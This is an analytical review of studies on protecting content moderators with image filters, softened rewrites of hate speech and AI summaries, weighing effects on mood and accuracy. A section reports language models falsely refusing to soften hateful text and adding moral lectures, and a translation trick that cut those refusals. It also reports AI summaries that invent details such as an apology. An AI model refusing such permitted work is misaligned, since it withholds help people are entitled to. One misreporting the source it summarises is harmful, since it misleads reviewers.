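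Hospitals face a similar problem with clinical photographs. *Visible Light Imaging*, a white paper on medical photography, recommends giving each member of staff graded viewing options, and showing patients a warning and a text description before they open a gruesome image. A description could also help moderators prepare themselves before uncovering an image.

### Google's test on live queues

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blur on Google moderators doing their normal work. The moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks. For the next two weeks, 76 of them reviewed greyscale images and 37 reviewed blurred images. They filled in the PANAS, a mood questionnaire, at the end of each period.

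Positive affect rose from 24.1 to 28.7 with greyscale and fell from 30.35 to 22.84 with blur. Neither filter significantly changed accuracy or negative affect, although Lewitzka and colleagues point out that the study was probably too small to detect a modest change in negative affect. Moderators commented that greyscale softened the images and that blur was frustrating to work with.

Moderators with greyscale could switch to colour for one image or for all of them, and those with blur could see the original by hovering over it. Moderators disliked the blur even though they could remove it, perhaps because hovering added a step to every item that needed a closer look. Das and colleagues describe this hover control when they introduce the Google study, but later in the same paper they call Google's blur non-interactive. A reader who saw only the later passage might wrongly conclude that moderators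 disliked the blur because they couldn't remove it.

The reveal controls also limit what we can learn from the accuracy result. Moderators who restored the original for every difficult image would have been as accurate as before, however much the filter hid.

No group worked without a filter for all four weeks, so a change in the queue or workload could have affected the scores. Before either group had a filter, the blur group also scored six points higher on positive affect, a level the greyscale group never reached. Groups with unusually high or low scores tend to drift back towards the average, but that alone would not have made the two groups swap places, and the moderators' comments fit the direction of both changes.

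### Six designs for blurred images

Das and colleagues ran their experiment on Mechanical Turk, with different workers for each of six designs. One group saw the original images, two saw images with a fixed blur, and three started with the strong blur and had a slider, click or hover control. Each worker judged nine images: three sexual, three graphic and three safe. Judging from the published percentages, most designs had 30 to 40 workers.

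The table shows how each group's accuracy differed from that of the group that saw the originals, and how many workers agreed that they "would feel emotionally drained from this work".

| Design | Difference in accuracy | Would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | 40% |
| Fixed blur, σ = 7 | −0.115 | 30% |
| Fixed blur, σ = 14 | −0.269 | 19% |
| Slider | −0.045 | 36% |
| Click | −0.016 | 51% |
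| Hover | +0.004 | 18% |

Accuracy here means the share of images a worker categorized correctly. Over nine images, each worker made about one more mistake with the medium fixed blur and between two and three more with the strong one. None of the three reveal controls significantly lowered accuracy, and none of the designs significantly changed how long the task took. But the groups were small, so the 4.5 percentage point drop in accuracy with the slider could be real, and a drop of that size would matter in a working review queue.

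The wellbeing results were more mixed than the accuracy results. Workers with the hover control scored significantly lower on emotional exhaustion than those who saw the originals, and workers with the slider had significantly higher positive affect. Negative affect barely differed between designs, and neither comfort nor the overall balance of good and bad feelings differed significantly. Comparing six designs on this many measures can easily produce one or two significant differences by chance.

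The exhaustion questions also asked workers to imagine doing the job every day, which they could only guess at after looking at nine pictures. Their answers may partly reflect how tedious the tool was, which would explain why workers who had to click repeatedly to uncover an image expected to be more exhausted than those who saw everything.

Das and colleagues recommend hover because it combined accuracy with low exhaustion. It is a reasonable choice among the six, but it is unclear why it seemed to help. The strong fixed blur gave workers no control and did nearly as well on exhaustion, which suggests that hiding the image matters more than letting workers control the blur. But the hover group must have uncovered enough of each image to judge it correctly. The researchers report clicks and mouse movements, but not how much of each image people saw.

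### Two larger experiments that found no benefit

Lewitzka and colleagues tested filters on many more people, though again on Mechanical Turk workers, few of whom had moderated before. They showed each person 32 images and asked whether each one broke rules modelled on Facebook's, and if so which rule. Twenty-four of the images had disgusted people in a pilot study, and eight were harmless. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

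In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see original, greyscale or blurred images. The task worsened mood and raised anxiety in all three groups, and neither filter made a significant difference. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which put the mood and anxiety results at about 17 to 25 times more likely if the filters had no effect than if they had one, given a standard assumption about how large an effect might be.

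The filters did not reduce intrusions either. People who saw blurred images had an estimated 42% more intrusions than those who saw the originals, but the plausible range ran from 6% fewer to about twice as many. The two groups rated their intrusions as about equally vivid and distressing.

In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format before they started. Seventy per cent chose the originals, 16% greyscale and 14% blur. About half of those who chose the originals said they wanted to make accurate decisions. Most people who chose a filter expected it to soften the images, and most said afterwards that it had. Yet their mood and anxiety worsened about as much as everyone else's. They had about as many intrusions but found them more distressing.

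This second result is weaker evidence than the first that these filters don't work. The people who chose a filter were probably more sensitive to disturbing pictures, as Lewitzka and colleagues suggest. If so, they might have felt much worse with the originals, and a filter that made them feel no worse than less sensitive people would have helped them. The first experiment assigned people at random, which rules out this explanation for its results.

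### Why the wellbeing results differ

Google, Das and colleagues, and Lewitzka and colleagues all found no significant reduction in negative affect from filters. Their results differ mainly on positive affect. It rose with greyscale and fell with blur at Google, rose with the slider in the experiment by Das and colleagues, and did not change with either filter in the experiments by Lewitzka and colleagues.

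Lewitzka and colleagues think that expectations explain part of the difference. Google's moderators had just spent two weeks with the originals, so they could see what the filter was for and may have reported the improvement they expected. This could explain the greyscale result, but not why blur made people feel worse. In Lewitzka and colleagues' second experiment, people who chose filters expected to benefit, but their scores were no better. Expectations seem to have affected what people said about the filter more than how they felt.

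A before-and-after design also gives people something to compare the filter with. After two weeks of colour, greyscale may bring a relief that someone who only ever sees greyscale has no reason to feel. Working moderators would notice the contrast when they first got the filter, but the relief could fade as they got used to it, and a two-week trial is too short to rule that out.

Control over each image may also matter, but perhaps only when using it takes almost no effort. Participants in the second experiment by Lewitzka and colleagues made one choice for all 32 images, while workers with the slider could adjust every picture. Google's moderators could also uncover each blurred image, but their positive affect fell. The click control allowed as much choice as hovering, but it had the worst exhaustion ratings of the six designs.

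The strength of the blur is another likely reason. Lewitzka and colleagues kept theirs weak enough for people to recognize what was in the picture. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, workers misjudged the most images under the fixed blur they expected to find least draining. People may be upset mainly by understanding what a picture shows, in which case a blur that leaves the violation recognizable won't spare them much. This is hard to check across the studies because Das and colleagues give the blur as a value of σ and Lewitzka and colleagues as a percentage.

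People may also imagine what the filter hides. A reviewer who sees a blurred figure on the ground might picture a corpse when the person is only asleep. In the first experiment, participants with blurred images rated their effort to imagine the missing details at 3.76 on a four-point scale, and those with greyscale images rated their effort to imagine the colours at 2.80. But the two groups answered different questions, and nobody randomly assigned participants to imagine the details or not. Imagining the details could plausibly cancel out the benefit of blurring, but this is untested.

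Finally, the mood questionnaire may have missed a drop in disgust. Lewitzka and colleagues chose pictures that caused disgust, but none of the ten negative words in the PANAS is "disgusted". A filter could have made the images less revolting without changing how nervous, guilty or hostile people felt. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Besançon and colleagues (2020) found that colour changes and painting-like effects made pictures of surgery less repulsive. However, the participants saw both versions, so they may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

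### Filters for video

*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of making video review less unpleasant. Three filtered the videos with blur, greyscale or cartoon rendering. The other three left the videos unchanged and added a text about how participants' work could prevent accidents, a short film with the same message, or pleasant clips of landscapes and baby animals between the work videos.

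The researchers recruited 280 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 for each of the six methods and 40 for a group with no help. Everyone watched ten videos of car crashes and answered three questions about each, covering the weather, the location and the number of cars involved. They rated the twenty PANAS emotions before and after. The table shows the average number of correct answers and how many of the negative emotions rose significantly.

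| Method | Correct answers, of 30 | Negative emotions that rose, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 22.38 | 6 |
| Blur | 18.00 | 5 |
| Greyscale | 21.08 | 6 |
| Cartoon rendering | 13.15 | 0 |
| Motivational text | 22.50 | 9 |
| Motivational film | 22.90 | 6 |
| Pleasant clips | 21.05 | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that cartoon rendering and pleasant clips reduce negative emotions. But they compared each group only with its own starting point, not with the other groups. A rise can barely reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another, even when the groups hardly differ. The counts also use the ordinary 5% threshold, not the stricter one the researchers set because they were testing twenty emotions.

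The losses in accuracy are clearer, even though Lee and colleagues report no significance test for them. The published averages and standard deviations put the loss at about 3.6 standard errors with blur and 8.6 with cartoon rendering, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The loss with greyscale is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. People who saw the cartoon version answered fewer than half the questions correctly, and they may have stayed calm partly because they couldn't make out what had happened.

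Lee and colleagues suspect that the anonymous workers rushed. In a follow-up study, nine people did the task under supervision on three consecutive days. The three who saw cartoons averaged 45.67 correct answers out of 60, compared with 44.67 for the three who saw the originals. Three people per group are far too few to settle the question. If careful viewers can get the same information from a cartoon, the filter may slow them down rather than cause more mistakes.

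Pleasant clips don't hide any evidence, and the small drop in correct answers could be chance. In the interviews, participants said the clips relaxed them but slowed the work. The result also doesn't fit well with the experiment by Cook and colleagues, where experienced moderators reported more distress when their breaks included pleasant pictures. Car crashes with no visible injuries are much milder than the posts in that experiment, so the clips may work only when reviewers aren't very distressed.

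Visual filters also leave the sound unchanged. One participant was still frightened after the picture had changed, and suggested filtering out screams and crying babies. Facebook's moderators could mute the audio, but doing so may hide a spoken threat or slur that breaks the rules. A transcript could preserve the words without the screams, though it would lose the tone of voice.

### Why the accuracy results are weak evidence

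None of these studies tested accuracy on the images where filters are most likely to cause mistakes. Das and colleagues excluded every image whose category was ambiguous. The remaining images are the kind that classifiers handle best, while people increasingly review the borderline cases. Workers who can recognize obvious pornography with a hover control may not be able to tell a medical photograph from a sexual one, or a staged injury from a real one.

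Lewitzka and colleagues made the task easier still. They asked pilot participants to describe the blurred images, and replaced any image that people could not identify or reduced its blur. They also preferred images on which people's verdicts were similar in every format. These choices made sense for a study of mood, because participants had to understand what they were looking at, but they removed many of the images on which a filter would have changed the decision.

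The researchers also excluded anyone who gave a wrong answer on more than three of the 14 clearest violations, which removed 15 people from the first experiment and two from the second. The accuracy score then used those same 14 images. In the first experiment, it averaged 13.56 for originals, 13.45 for blur and 13.43 for greyscale. With the least accurate people excluded and almost everyone near the maximum, the score had little room to show a difference.

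The results also leave out false alarms, because the first experiment excluded 40 people who wrongly flagged any of the eight harmless images. Lewitzka and colleagues do not report how many of the excluded people had seen each format. The three groups ended up almost equal in size, which suggests that the filters did not cause many more exclusions in one group than in another, but scoring everyone would have settled the point. The researchers describe the accuracy check as exploratory and call for a proper test.

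Google's study used real queues, which avoided the problem of hand-picked images. But if most of the items were harmless, overall accuracy could have stayed the same while reviewers caught a smaller share of the harmful ones. Lewitzka and colleagues cite reports that employers expect moderators to be 98% accurate while spending less than 30 seconds on each item. For a moderator who is 98% accurate, a filter that lowers accuracy by one percentage point increases mistakes by half, from 2% to 3% of items.

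### When removing colour changes the verdict

A filter can also change a decision without hiding any relevant fact, because some people judge more harshly when they feel disgusted. The best evidence comes from mock juries, in which volunteers read about a trial and give a verdict. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* summarizes two experiments by Jessica Salerno (2017), with 193 and 354 online participants. All participants read about a murder trial, including descriptions of the victim's injuries, and saw neutral photographs. Some also saw gruesome photographs of the victim, in colour or in black and white.

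The colour photographs disgusted people and so made them more likely to convict. The black-and-white versions did not have this effect, although they contained the same information relevant to the verdict. ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017) reports that in Salerno's earlier research, a combination of anger and disgust had made jurors more confident in a guilty verdict. Anger did not explain the effect of the colour photographs in either of the new experiments.

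Salerno's second experiment was less clear-cut. The direct difference between colour and black and white was only marginally significant. Salerno also varied the strength of the defence evidence. Gruesome photographs, whether in colour or not, made people who are unusually aware of their own bodily sensations less responsive to it, so greyscale did not fully remove the bias for them.

Other mock-jury studies give mixed support. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) reviewed nine experiments on whether emotions explain the effect of gruesome evidence on verdicts. Disgust explained the effect in three of the six experiments that examined it, including both of Salerno's, which van Doorn and colleagues rated as the strongest. General negative affect did not explain it. If that is right, a mood questionnaire without a question about disgust could miss the emotion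 that changes people's decisions.

Gruesomeness itself has a small effect on verdicts. Van Doorn and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues, which found slightly more guilty verdicts with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones, and a larger difference between gruesome photographs and none. One of the reviewed experiments shows the same pattern. Wisconsin Law Journal's *the grim power of grim evidence* (2007) reports that 8.8% of mock jurors convicted without photographs, 38.2% with neutral photographs and 41.2% with gruesome ones. The experiment had 102 participants, about 34 per group, so the difference between the neutral and gruesome groups is one juror.

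Seeing a picture may therefore matter more than its colour. A later experiment by Salerno and Phalen (2020), whose abstract is reproduced on Open Casebook, used the case of a man who lost his leg in a car accident and sued the maker of a guardrail. People who saw a picture of the severed leg were more disgusted than those who only read about it. That disgust made them more favourable to the man's other evidence, even evidence unrelated to the injury. A reviewer who reads a description instead of looking at the image might be less prone to this bias, but would depend on whoever wrote the description.

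Some decisions seem less affected. In *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Forensic Judgments*, Phalen (2018) asked forensic psychologists and laypeople to judge whether a defendant was competent to stand trial and legally sane. They saw the same gruesome photographs in colour or in black and white, or read a written description instead. The format made no difference to either group's judgments. This may be because disgust makes people want to blame someone, which matters more for a verdict of guilt than for an assessment of a defendant's mental state.

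Similar effects could appear in moderation, although moderators do not decide whether anyone is guilty. If a rule bans "excessively gory" images, part of the reviewer's job is to judge how revolting a picture is. Greyscale could make a wound seem milder, so the reviewer would flag only worse injuries. In signal detection terms, the reviewer's threshold for flagging would rise, and more violations would stay up for users, who see them in colour. For other rules, less disgust could improve decisions. For example, a reviewer judging whether a video documents a war crime or celebrates it may weigh the caption more fairly if the video is in greyscale.

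None of the moderation experiments directly tested whether greyscale changes how often reviewers flag images under each rule. A platform could test this by showing the same images to some reviewers in colour and to others in greyscale. If greyscale lowered the number of flags only under the rules about gore, reviewers could keep the filter on for everything else and switch to colour when applying those rules.

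## Rewriting harmful text in milder words

Greyscale can make a photograph of a wound less disgusting without hiding what happened, but an insult or a threat hurts because of what it means. A program can soften it only by changing or hiding words, which can change the reviewer's decision. For example, rewriting "I'll kill you" as "I'm furious with you" may keep the anger, but it removes the threat.

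In the *HateBuffer* experiment, people who reviewed softened comments felt about as bad afterwards as people who read the originals, but they rated the comments as less hateful. These results count against softening, although the experiment was small and participants said the softening helped.

Milder words also do little to make frightening events less frightening to read about. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026), a language model replaced sensational words in news text with neutral ones. An emotion classifier, rather than human readers, then scored the text. The anger score fell by about 29%, but the fear score hardly changed, and fear was especially hard to reduce in stories about conflicts and disasters.

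### From the original comment to a milder version

HateBuffer took its comments from K-HATERS, a large collection of Korean news comments. Annotators had already marked the target and the offensive phrase in each hateful comment. One of the milder comments, translated from Korean, reads "As expected, Korea's downfall is once again caused by women". The target is "women" and the offensive phrase is "downfall".

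The software puts a grey cover over the target, because abuse tends to hurt readers more when they belong to the group under attack. It also replaces the offensive phrase with a euphemism. To generate the euphemisms, the researchers sent each comment to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They told it to act as a moderator of news comments, reword only the marked phrase and keep the meaning. The model returned ten versions.

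The researchers then used embeddings to discard versions that had strayed too far from the original. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related content usually get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The researchers kept versions that scored above 0.7, and two of them chose the best three by hand.

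In the example, the reviewer sees "As expected, Korea's embarrassing moment is once again caused by", followed by a grey box. The reviewer can switch between the three euphemisms, click the box to see the target, or click the euphemism to see the original wording. Because the software changes only one phrase, the result can read awkwardly. One participant used this awkwardness as a cue and checked the original only when a sentence didn't fit with the ones around it.

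### Mood, speed and accuracy

Eighty people took part, most in their twenties, and 11 had moderated an online community. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20, balanced for age, gender and sensitivity to hate speech. The first group saw the original text with the target highlighted and the offensive phrase underlined. The second saw the text with only the target covered, and the third saw it with only the offensive phrase reworded. The fourth used the full system, which did both and let them reveal the target and the original phrase.

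All participants reviewed the same 100 comments, half of them hateful. They rated each comment's hatefulness from 1 to 5 and chose whether to keep or delete it. The harmless comments also had marked words and, where relevant, covers and rewordings, so participants couldn't treat those as signs of hate speech.

| | Originals | Covering | Rewording | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood before and after (−24 to 24) | 12.0, 2.0 | 10.7, 2.7 | 10.4, 0.2 | 10.4, −0.3 |
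| Fatigue before and after (−28 to 54) | 2.6, 9.1 | 2.3, 6.2 | 2.8, 8.4 | 3.8, 10.5 |
| Severity rating of hateful comments | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Catch rate | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False alarm rate (calculated) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

Mood worsened and fatigue rose in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly afterwards. The group with covered targets worsened least on both measures, but with 20 people per group the experiment could have detected only a large benefit. Even so, 75% of the rewording group agreed that the softer phrases had protected their mental wellbeing, and 45% of the covering group said the same of the covers.

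One possible explanation is that rewording made the task longer. Participants spent 44% more time on the same comments, so they were exposed to milder material for longer. Many also put effort into working out what the original had said. At that pace, a reviewer would get through about 30% fewer comments in a shift.

The differences in accuracy and catch rate were not significant either, but this is weak evidence that the shields are safe. Individual catch rates in the control group ranged from 5% to 98%, so the drop of eight percentage points with covered targets could be chance. The results are also compatible with a true drop of 20 points.

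The full system had the highest catch rate, but people using it seem to have flagged comments more readily without becoming better at telling hateful comments from harmless ones. They caught about nine more of every 100 hateful comments than the control group and also deleted about nine more of every 100 harmless ones. The second figure is calculated from the catch rate and accuracy. Because half the comments were hateful, the false alarm rate equals the catch rate plus one, minus twice the accuracy. *HateBuffer* suggests that uncertainty about the wording made people read more carefully, but flagging more readily is a simpler explanation, and the false alarms support it. One participant in the rewording group said she often deleted comments after imagining the worst case.

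If that difference is real, it would matter more in a queue with few violations. If 100 of 1,000 comments were hateful, the same change would lead reviewers to catch nine more hateful comments and wrongly delete about 80 more comments that weren't hateful.

### Relief or distortion

All three shielded groups rated the hateful comments as significantly less severe than the control group did. This could be a sign of relief, since a comment that reads as milder exposes the reviewer to less hostility, and the difference might add up over years of work. In interviews, some participants said the softer phrases did not offend them, and others felt less at risk of picking up the commenters' prejudices. The milder impression did not stop the groups with rewording from acting, as they deleted at least as many of the hateful comments as the control group.

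But the commenters had written the originals, which were just as hateful as before. If a platform uses severity ratings to decide between a warning and a suspension, or to choose which cases to escalate, a lower rating could mean a lighter penalty for the same abuse.

The evidence that the shield distorted ratings is stronger than the evidence that it brought relief, because ratings fell but mood did not improve. The researchers also rescaled each person's ratings against that person's own ratings of all 100 comments. If the shield had lowered every rating by the same amount, the rescaled scores would not have changed. They fell, which suggests that hateful comments stood out less from harmless ones. This may be partly because harmless comments were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall.

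A manager could correct for rewriting software that lowered every severity rating by 0.3, but not for software that turns a nasty comment and a vicious one into nearly the same text. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested how often this happens when people ask a language model to polish a message before they send it. They used four models and scored the hostility of the results with other programs trained to rate toxicity.

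One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrote two comments that had scored 0.33 and 0.93 for toxicity. The new versions scored 0.04 and 0.01, so the more hostile comment now looked slightly milder than the other. Across all the messages, the model reduced differences in toxicity mostly among the more toxic ones. A one-point rise in the original's score raised the rewritten version's score by 0.59 points among milder messages, but by only 0.06 among more toxic ones.

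Chen and Chen then retrained a program on polished messages to test whether familiarity with them would help. The retrained program recovered 39% of the lost information about toxicity. Reviewers might likewise learn to read some softened text correctly, but practice can't restore differences that the rewrite has erased.

The loss of information depended heavily on how much of the text the model changed. Qwen3-14B altered about 10% of the words and preserved nearly all the information, while Llama altered 36% of the words and preserved 42% of the information. This favours rewording single phrases, as HateBuffer does, over rewriting whole comments. But HateBuffer changes the phrases that carry the hostility, and nobody has repeated the test with human reviewers.

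*AraDetox* (2026) is more encouraging. Human raters judged that between 86% and 93% of language-model rewrites of offensive Arabic posts kept the original meaning, including the claim, the target and the author's stance. This is compatible with Chen and Chen's results, because a rewrite can preserve what someone claims about a group while losing how viciously they said it. Such a rewrite may be enough for a reviewer who checks posts for false claims, but not for one who has to judge harassment. GPT's rewrites tended to add more material than those by Google's Gemini, so a reviewer could be judging words the user never wrote.

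### What a similarity score misses

The 0.7 cut-off was meant to remove rewrites that had changed the meaning, but cosine similarity is a poor test of severity and can stay high even when a rewrite reverses the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares versions of a long sentence saying that extra funding may be available for some grants. Adding "very well" after "may" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

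Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, found the same weakness in eleven embedding programs. Two sentences with the same sentiment, such as two favourable film reviews, scored on average at most 0.064 higher in similarity than two with opposite sentiments. A simple classifier could identify the sentiment from the embeddings with up to 91% accuracy, so they did contain this information, but it had little influence on the similarity score. In the three programs tested on hate speech, hateful and harmless tweets were almost as similar to each other as tweets of the same kind, and the simple classifier also failed to tell them apart. The tests did not include the OpenAI embedding that the HateBuffer researchers used.

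In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) scored several ways of cleaning up hate speech by how similar the result was to the original. Deleting the toxic words scored 0.96, while full rewrites by GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 0.74. A reviewer may need to know that a comment contained a slur, but couldn't tell from a score of 0.96 that one had been removed. Yuan and colleagues also tried a 0.70 cut-off on other toxic texts and found that it agreed only moderately with a language model's judgment of whether the meaning had survived.

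In HateBuffer, the unchanged words help keep the score high, especially in a long comment. The cut-off can also reject good rewrites. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, note that comparing a rewrite only with its source works badly when the text needs a lot of rewording. They recommend also comparing it with a milder version written by a person, but a live queue has no such version. A more direct check would be to have some people rate the originals and others rate the rewrites, then discard rewording methods that change how the comments rank by severity.

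### When the wording decides the case

Looking back at their decisions after the experiment, people in the covering and rewording groups said they wanted to delete some comments they had kept. Many of these comments contained slurs, such as "Feminazi", that the software had covered or replaced with neutral terms. This is some of the clearest evidence of harm from shielding. People with the full system could uncover such words, which may also have contributed to their higher catch rate.

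Covering the target can hide whether a rule applies. *xList-Hate* (2026) compares definitions of hate speech from international organizations and platforms, and finds that they all combine hostile content with an attack on a protected group. One participant said she wouldn't have considered the example comment hate speech if the covered word had been "criminals" instead of "women". Another said that calling someone incompetent might be a fair opinion, depending on who it was about.

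A reviewer could learn from a label on the cover, such as "gender" or "nationality", that a comment attacks a protected group without having to see a slur. The label would not show whether the author had used a slur, so the reviewer would also need a note about that. Both would depend on software recognizing the group and the slur correctly.

Rewriting harmful text is harder when people disguise what they mean. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) lists methods such as spelling a word in another script, using an emoji that resembles the thing meant, or dividing words differently so that a hidden phrase appears. A model that doesn't recognize the disguise may reword the innocent surface meaning and lose the hidden one. Even if it does recognize the disguise, it may replace it with plain language, so the reviewer can't see that the author was trying to evade the rules.

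*Lost in Moderation* (2025) explains that people can express hatred through stereotypes or sarcasm without using a slur. Software that only rewords offensive phrases would leave such comments unchanged. Other people repeat a slur to reclaim it or to argue against those who use it. If the software softens the slur in a post that condemns it, the reviewer may no longer understand what its author is objecting to.

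### Refusals and over-softening

Language models sometimes refuse to soften hate speech because the text triggers their safety training. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to soften such text and found that they refused between about 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. They also counted answers in which the model added a moral lecture. The refused texts were generally more toxic than average and were disproportionately about nationality, religion and politics.

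This means the shield is most likely to fail on the comments where reviewers need it most. In a study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o mini at first failed to soften 4,103 of 11,905 hateful posts. A second prompt softened 474 of them, leaving about 30% of the posts without a milder version. Newer models may refuse less often, but a review tool still needs a rule for what to show when the model declines. If the tool shows the original, reviewers see the worst comments without warning.

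Im and colleagues reduced refusals on one English dataset from 11.8% to 1.1% by translating posts into Chinese, softening the Chinese text and translating it back. This is risky for moderation because each translation can lose the force of a slur or the meaning of a coded term.

When a model does rewrite the text, it can remove too much. *Text Detoxification* (2025) prompts the model to remove or neutralize threats, intimidation and politically sensitive material while preserving the original meaning. The model can't do both when a message contains only a threat. If it removes the threat, the reviewer sees an acceptable message and leaves the original online. HateBuffer prompted its model to change only the marked phrase, which limits the damage, but a euphemism can still turn a threat into a complaint.

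### What would be harder in a live queue

In the HateBuffer experiment, people had marked the words to cover and reword. A live system would need a program to find the target and the offensive phrase in every new comment, and that program could miss or mismark them, as programs that mask parts of images can. The control group also saw marked words, so the experiment did not compare the system with ordinary unmarked comments.

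The researchers chose comments that made sense without the news article and whose labels they agreed on, so the set probably contained fewer hard cases than a real queue. They also picked the final euphemisms by hand. On a platform, someone would have to read each original comment to do this, and would be exposed to the harmful text. Without that step, reviewers would see some of the poor rewrites that the researchers filtered out.

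The experiment didn't test appeals, which would add a difficulty because users would defend the words they wrote, while the first reviewer may have judged a different version. For a fair appeal, the platform would need to record the version the first reviewer saw and any words they uncovered, and show the original to the person handling the appeal.

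## AI summaries, labels and explanations

Software that rewords single phrases leaves most of an item for the reviewer to read. Other AI tools summarize the whole item, mark the passage that seems to break a rule, or explain why the item should be removed. These tools differ greatly in how much harmful material they spare the reviewer.

A summary replaces the original, at least at first. A reviewer who reads a three-sentence summary of a 200-message conversation avoids nearly all of it, and one who reads a description of a killing avoids the pictures and sound. Describing an image in words probably softens it, as Salerno and Phalen's experiment with the severed leg suggests. It is less clear how much a summary of abusive text would help, since it still has to convey what the abuse was.

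A label names a category, such as "threat", and a highlight marks the words that led to that label. Both refer to the original material, which the reviewer still sees, so they can only warn the reviewer about harmful content and make it faster to find.

An explanation gives reasons for a verdict, for instance that a post should be removed because it compares immigrants to insects. Showing it beside the original post gives the reviewer more to read and may repeat the worst words. A reviewer who reads only the explanation gets a summary that favours one side. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's actual decision process.

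No published experiment appears to have tested how using summaries to shield moderators affects their wellbeing or the number of violations they miss. *HateBuffer* reviews earlier work on methods such as blurred images, cues that draw attention to problem passages, and generated descriptions of a post's implied prejudice. The evidence on summaries comes from news, medicine and checking AI agents, but several experiments on labels and explanations used moderation tasks.

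### How a summary goes wrong

A summary can leave out an important fact, add one that isn't in the original, make the material sound milder than it is, or lose the order and context that give a message its meaning.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Two of the three produced notes that documented a physical examination when the consultation had taken place by telephone. They had recorded what patients said about their health as a doctor's findings. A moderation summary could contain the same kind of mistake, such as a statement that a user owns a weapon when the user only talked about wanting one.

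People make such mistakes too. In one clinician's note, "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against their transcripts and, by a strict standard, found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A fair test of AI summaries would therefore compare them with what a tired moderator takes in from 200 messages.

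The best evidence that AI summaries soften their sources comes from news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares articles with summaries by three AI browsers. On average, 34.8% of negative articles got a more neutral summary, while 8.8% of neutral articles got a more negative one. Of the articles that expressed fear, 21.2% got a summary that expressed less, but 11.7% of articles without fear got a summary that expressed some. Programs scored the tone, so some of these changes are probably scoring errors.

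Summaries also tone down praise. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the most common change in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. Most models tested changed the overall slant in about 15% of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%. Like milder wording, a drift towards neutral makes vicious and merely rude items look more alike to a reviewer.

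Buyers of summarizing software may not notice when it changes the framing of a text, meaning the word choices that guide how a reader interprets the same facts. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a study of 27 summarization models, explains that the usual quality measures largely miss these changes. A platform could choose the program with the best score and still get summaries in which threats read like complaints.

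Long conversations add another problem, because a message's meaning can depend on a much earlier one. "I'll do it tomorrow" is harmless or alarming depending on what "it" refers to, which may be 50 messages back. Models also don't treat all parts of a long text equally. In the study of reviews and news interviews, how much of the content the summaries kept depended on whether it came from the beginning, the middle or the end.

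### One conversation, summarized twice

In a hypothetical example, a gardening club's online forum bans threats to damage another member's plot. A reviewer has to judge a private chat of 40 messages between two members, Ana and Ben.

In message 4, Ben complains about shade and writes that he will rip out Ana's tomatoes. In message 6 he says he was joking, and in messages 10 to 15 he and Ana swap seeds. Later they fall out over a shared hose. In message 31 Ben writes that he is "doing it Saturday at six, before anyone's there", and in message 33 Ana asks him to leave her plants alone. The last few messages are about a compost delivery.

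A language model asked for a short summary might write: "Ben and Ana disagree about shade and a shared hose. Ben jokes about moving Ana's tomatoes but apologizes, and they end up swapping seeds."

A reviewer who read only this summary would close the case. The summary leaves out the plan for Saturday and Ana's request, softens "rip out" to "moving", and invents an apology. It also puts the seed swap at the end, which makes the quarrel seem to be over, but the swap came before the quarrel. A reviewer who checked each statement against the chat would find some basis for every one except the apology.

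A structured summary has the same fields every time, and each entry links to the messages it came from.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened act | Ripping out Ana's tomatoes | Message 4 |
| Taken back? | Called a joke, before the later plan | Message 6 |
| Time or place | "Saturday at six, before anyone's there" | Message 31 |
| Response of the person threatened | Asks Ben to leave her plants alone | Message 33 |
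| Tools or preparation | None found | – |

The reviewer can open four of the 40 messages and see that Ben named a time after calling the threat a joke. Each link should also show a few messages on either side, because the reviewer can't tell what "it" refers to from message 31 alone.

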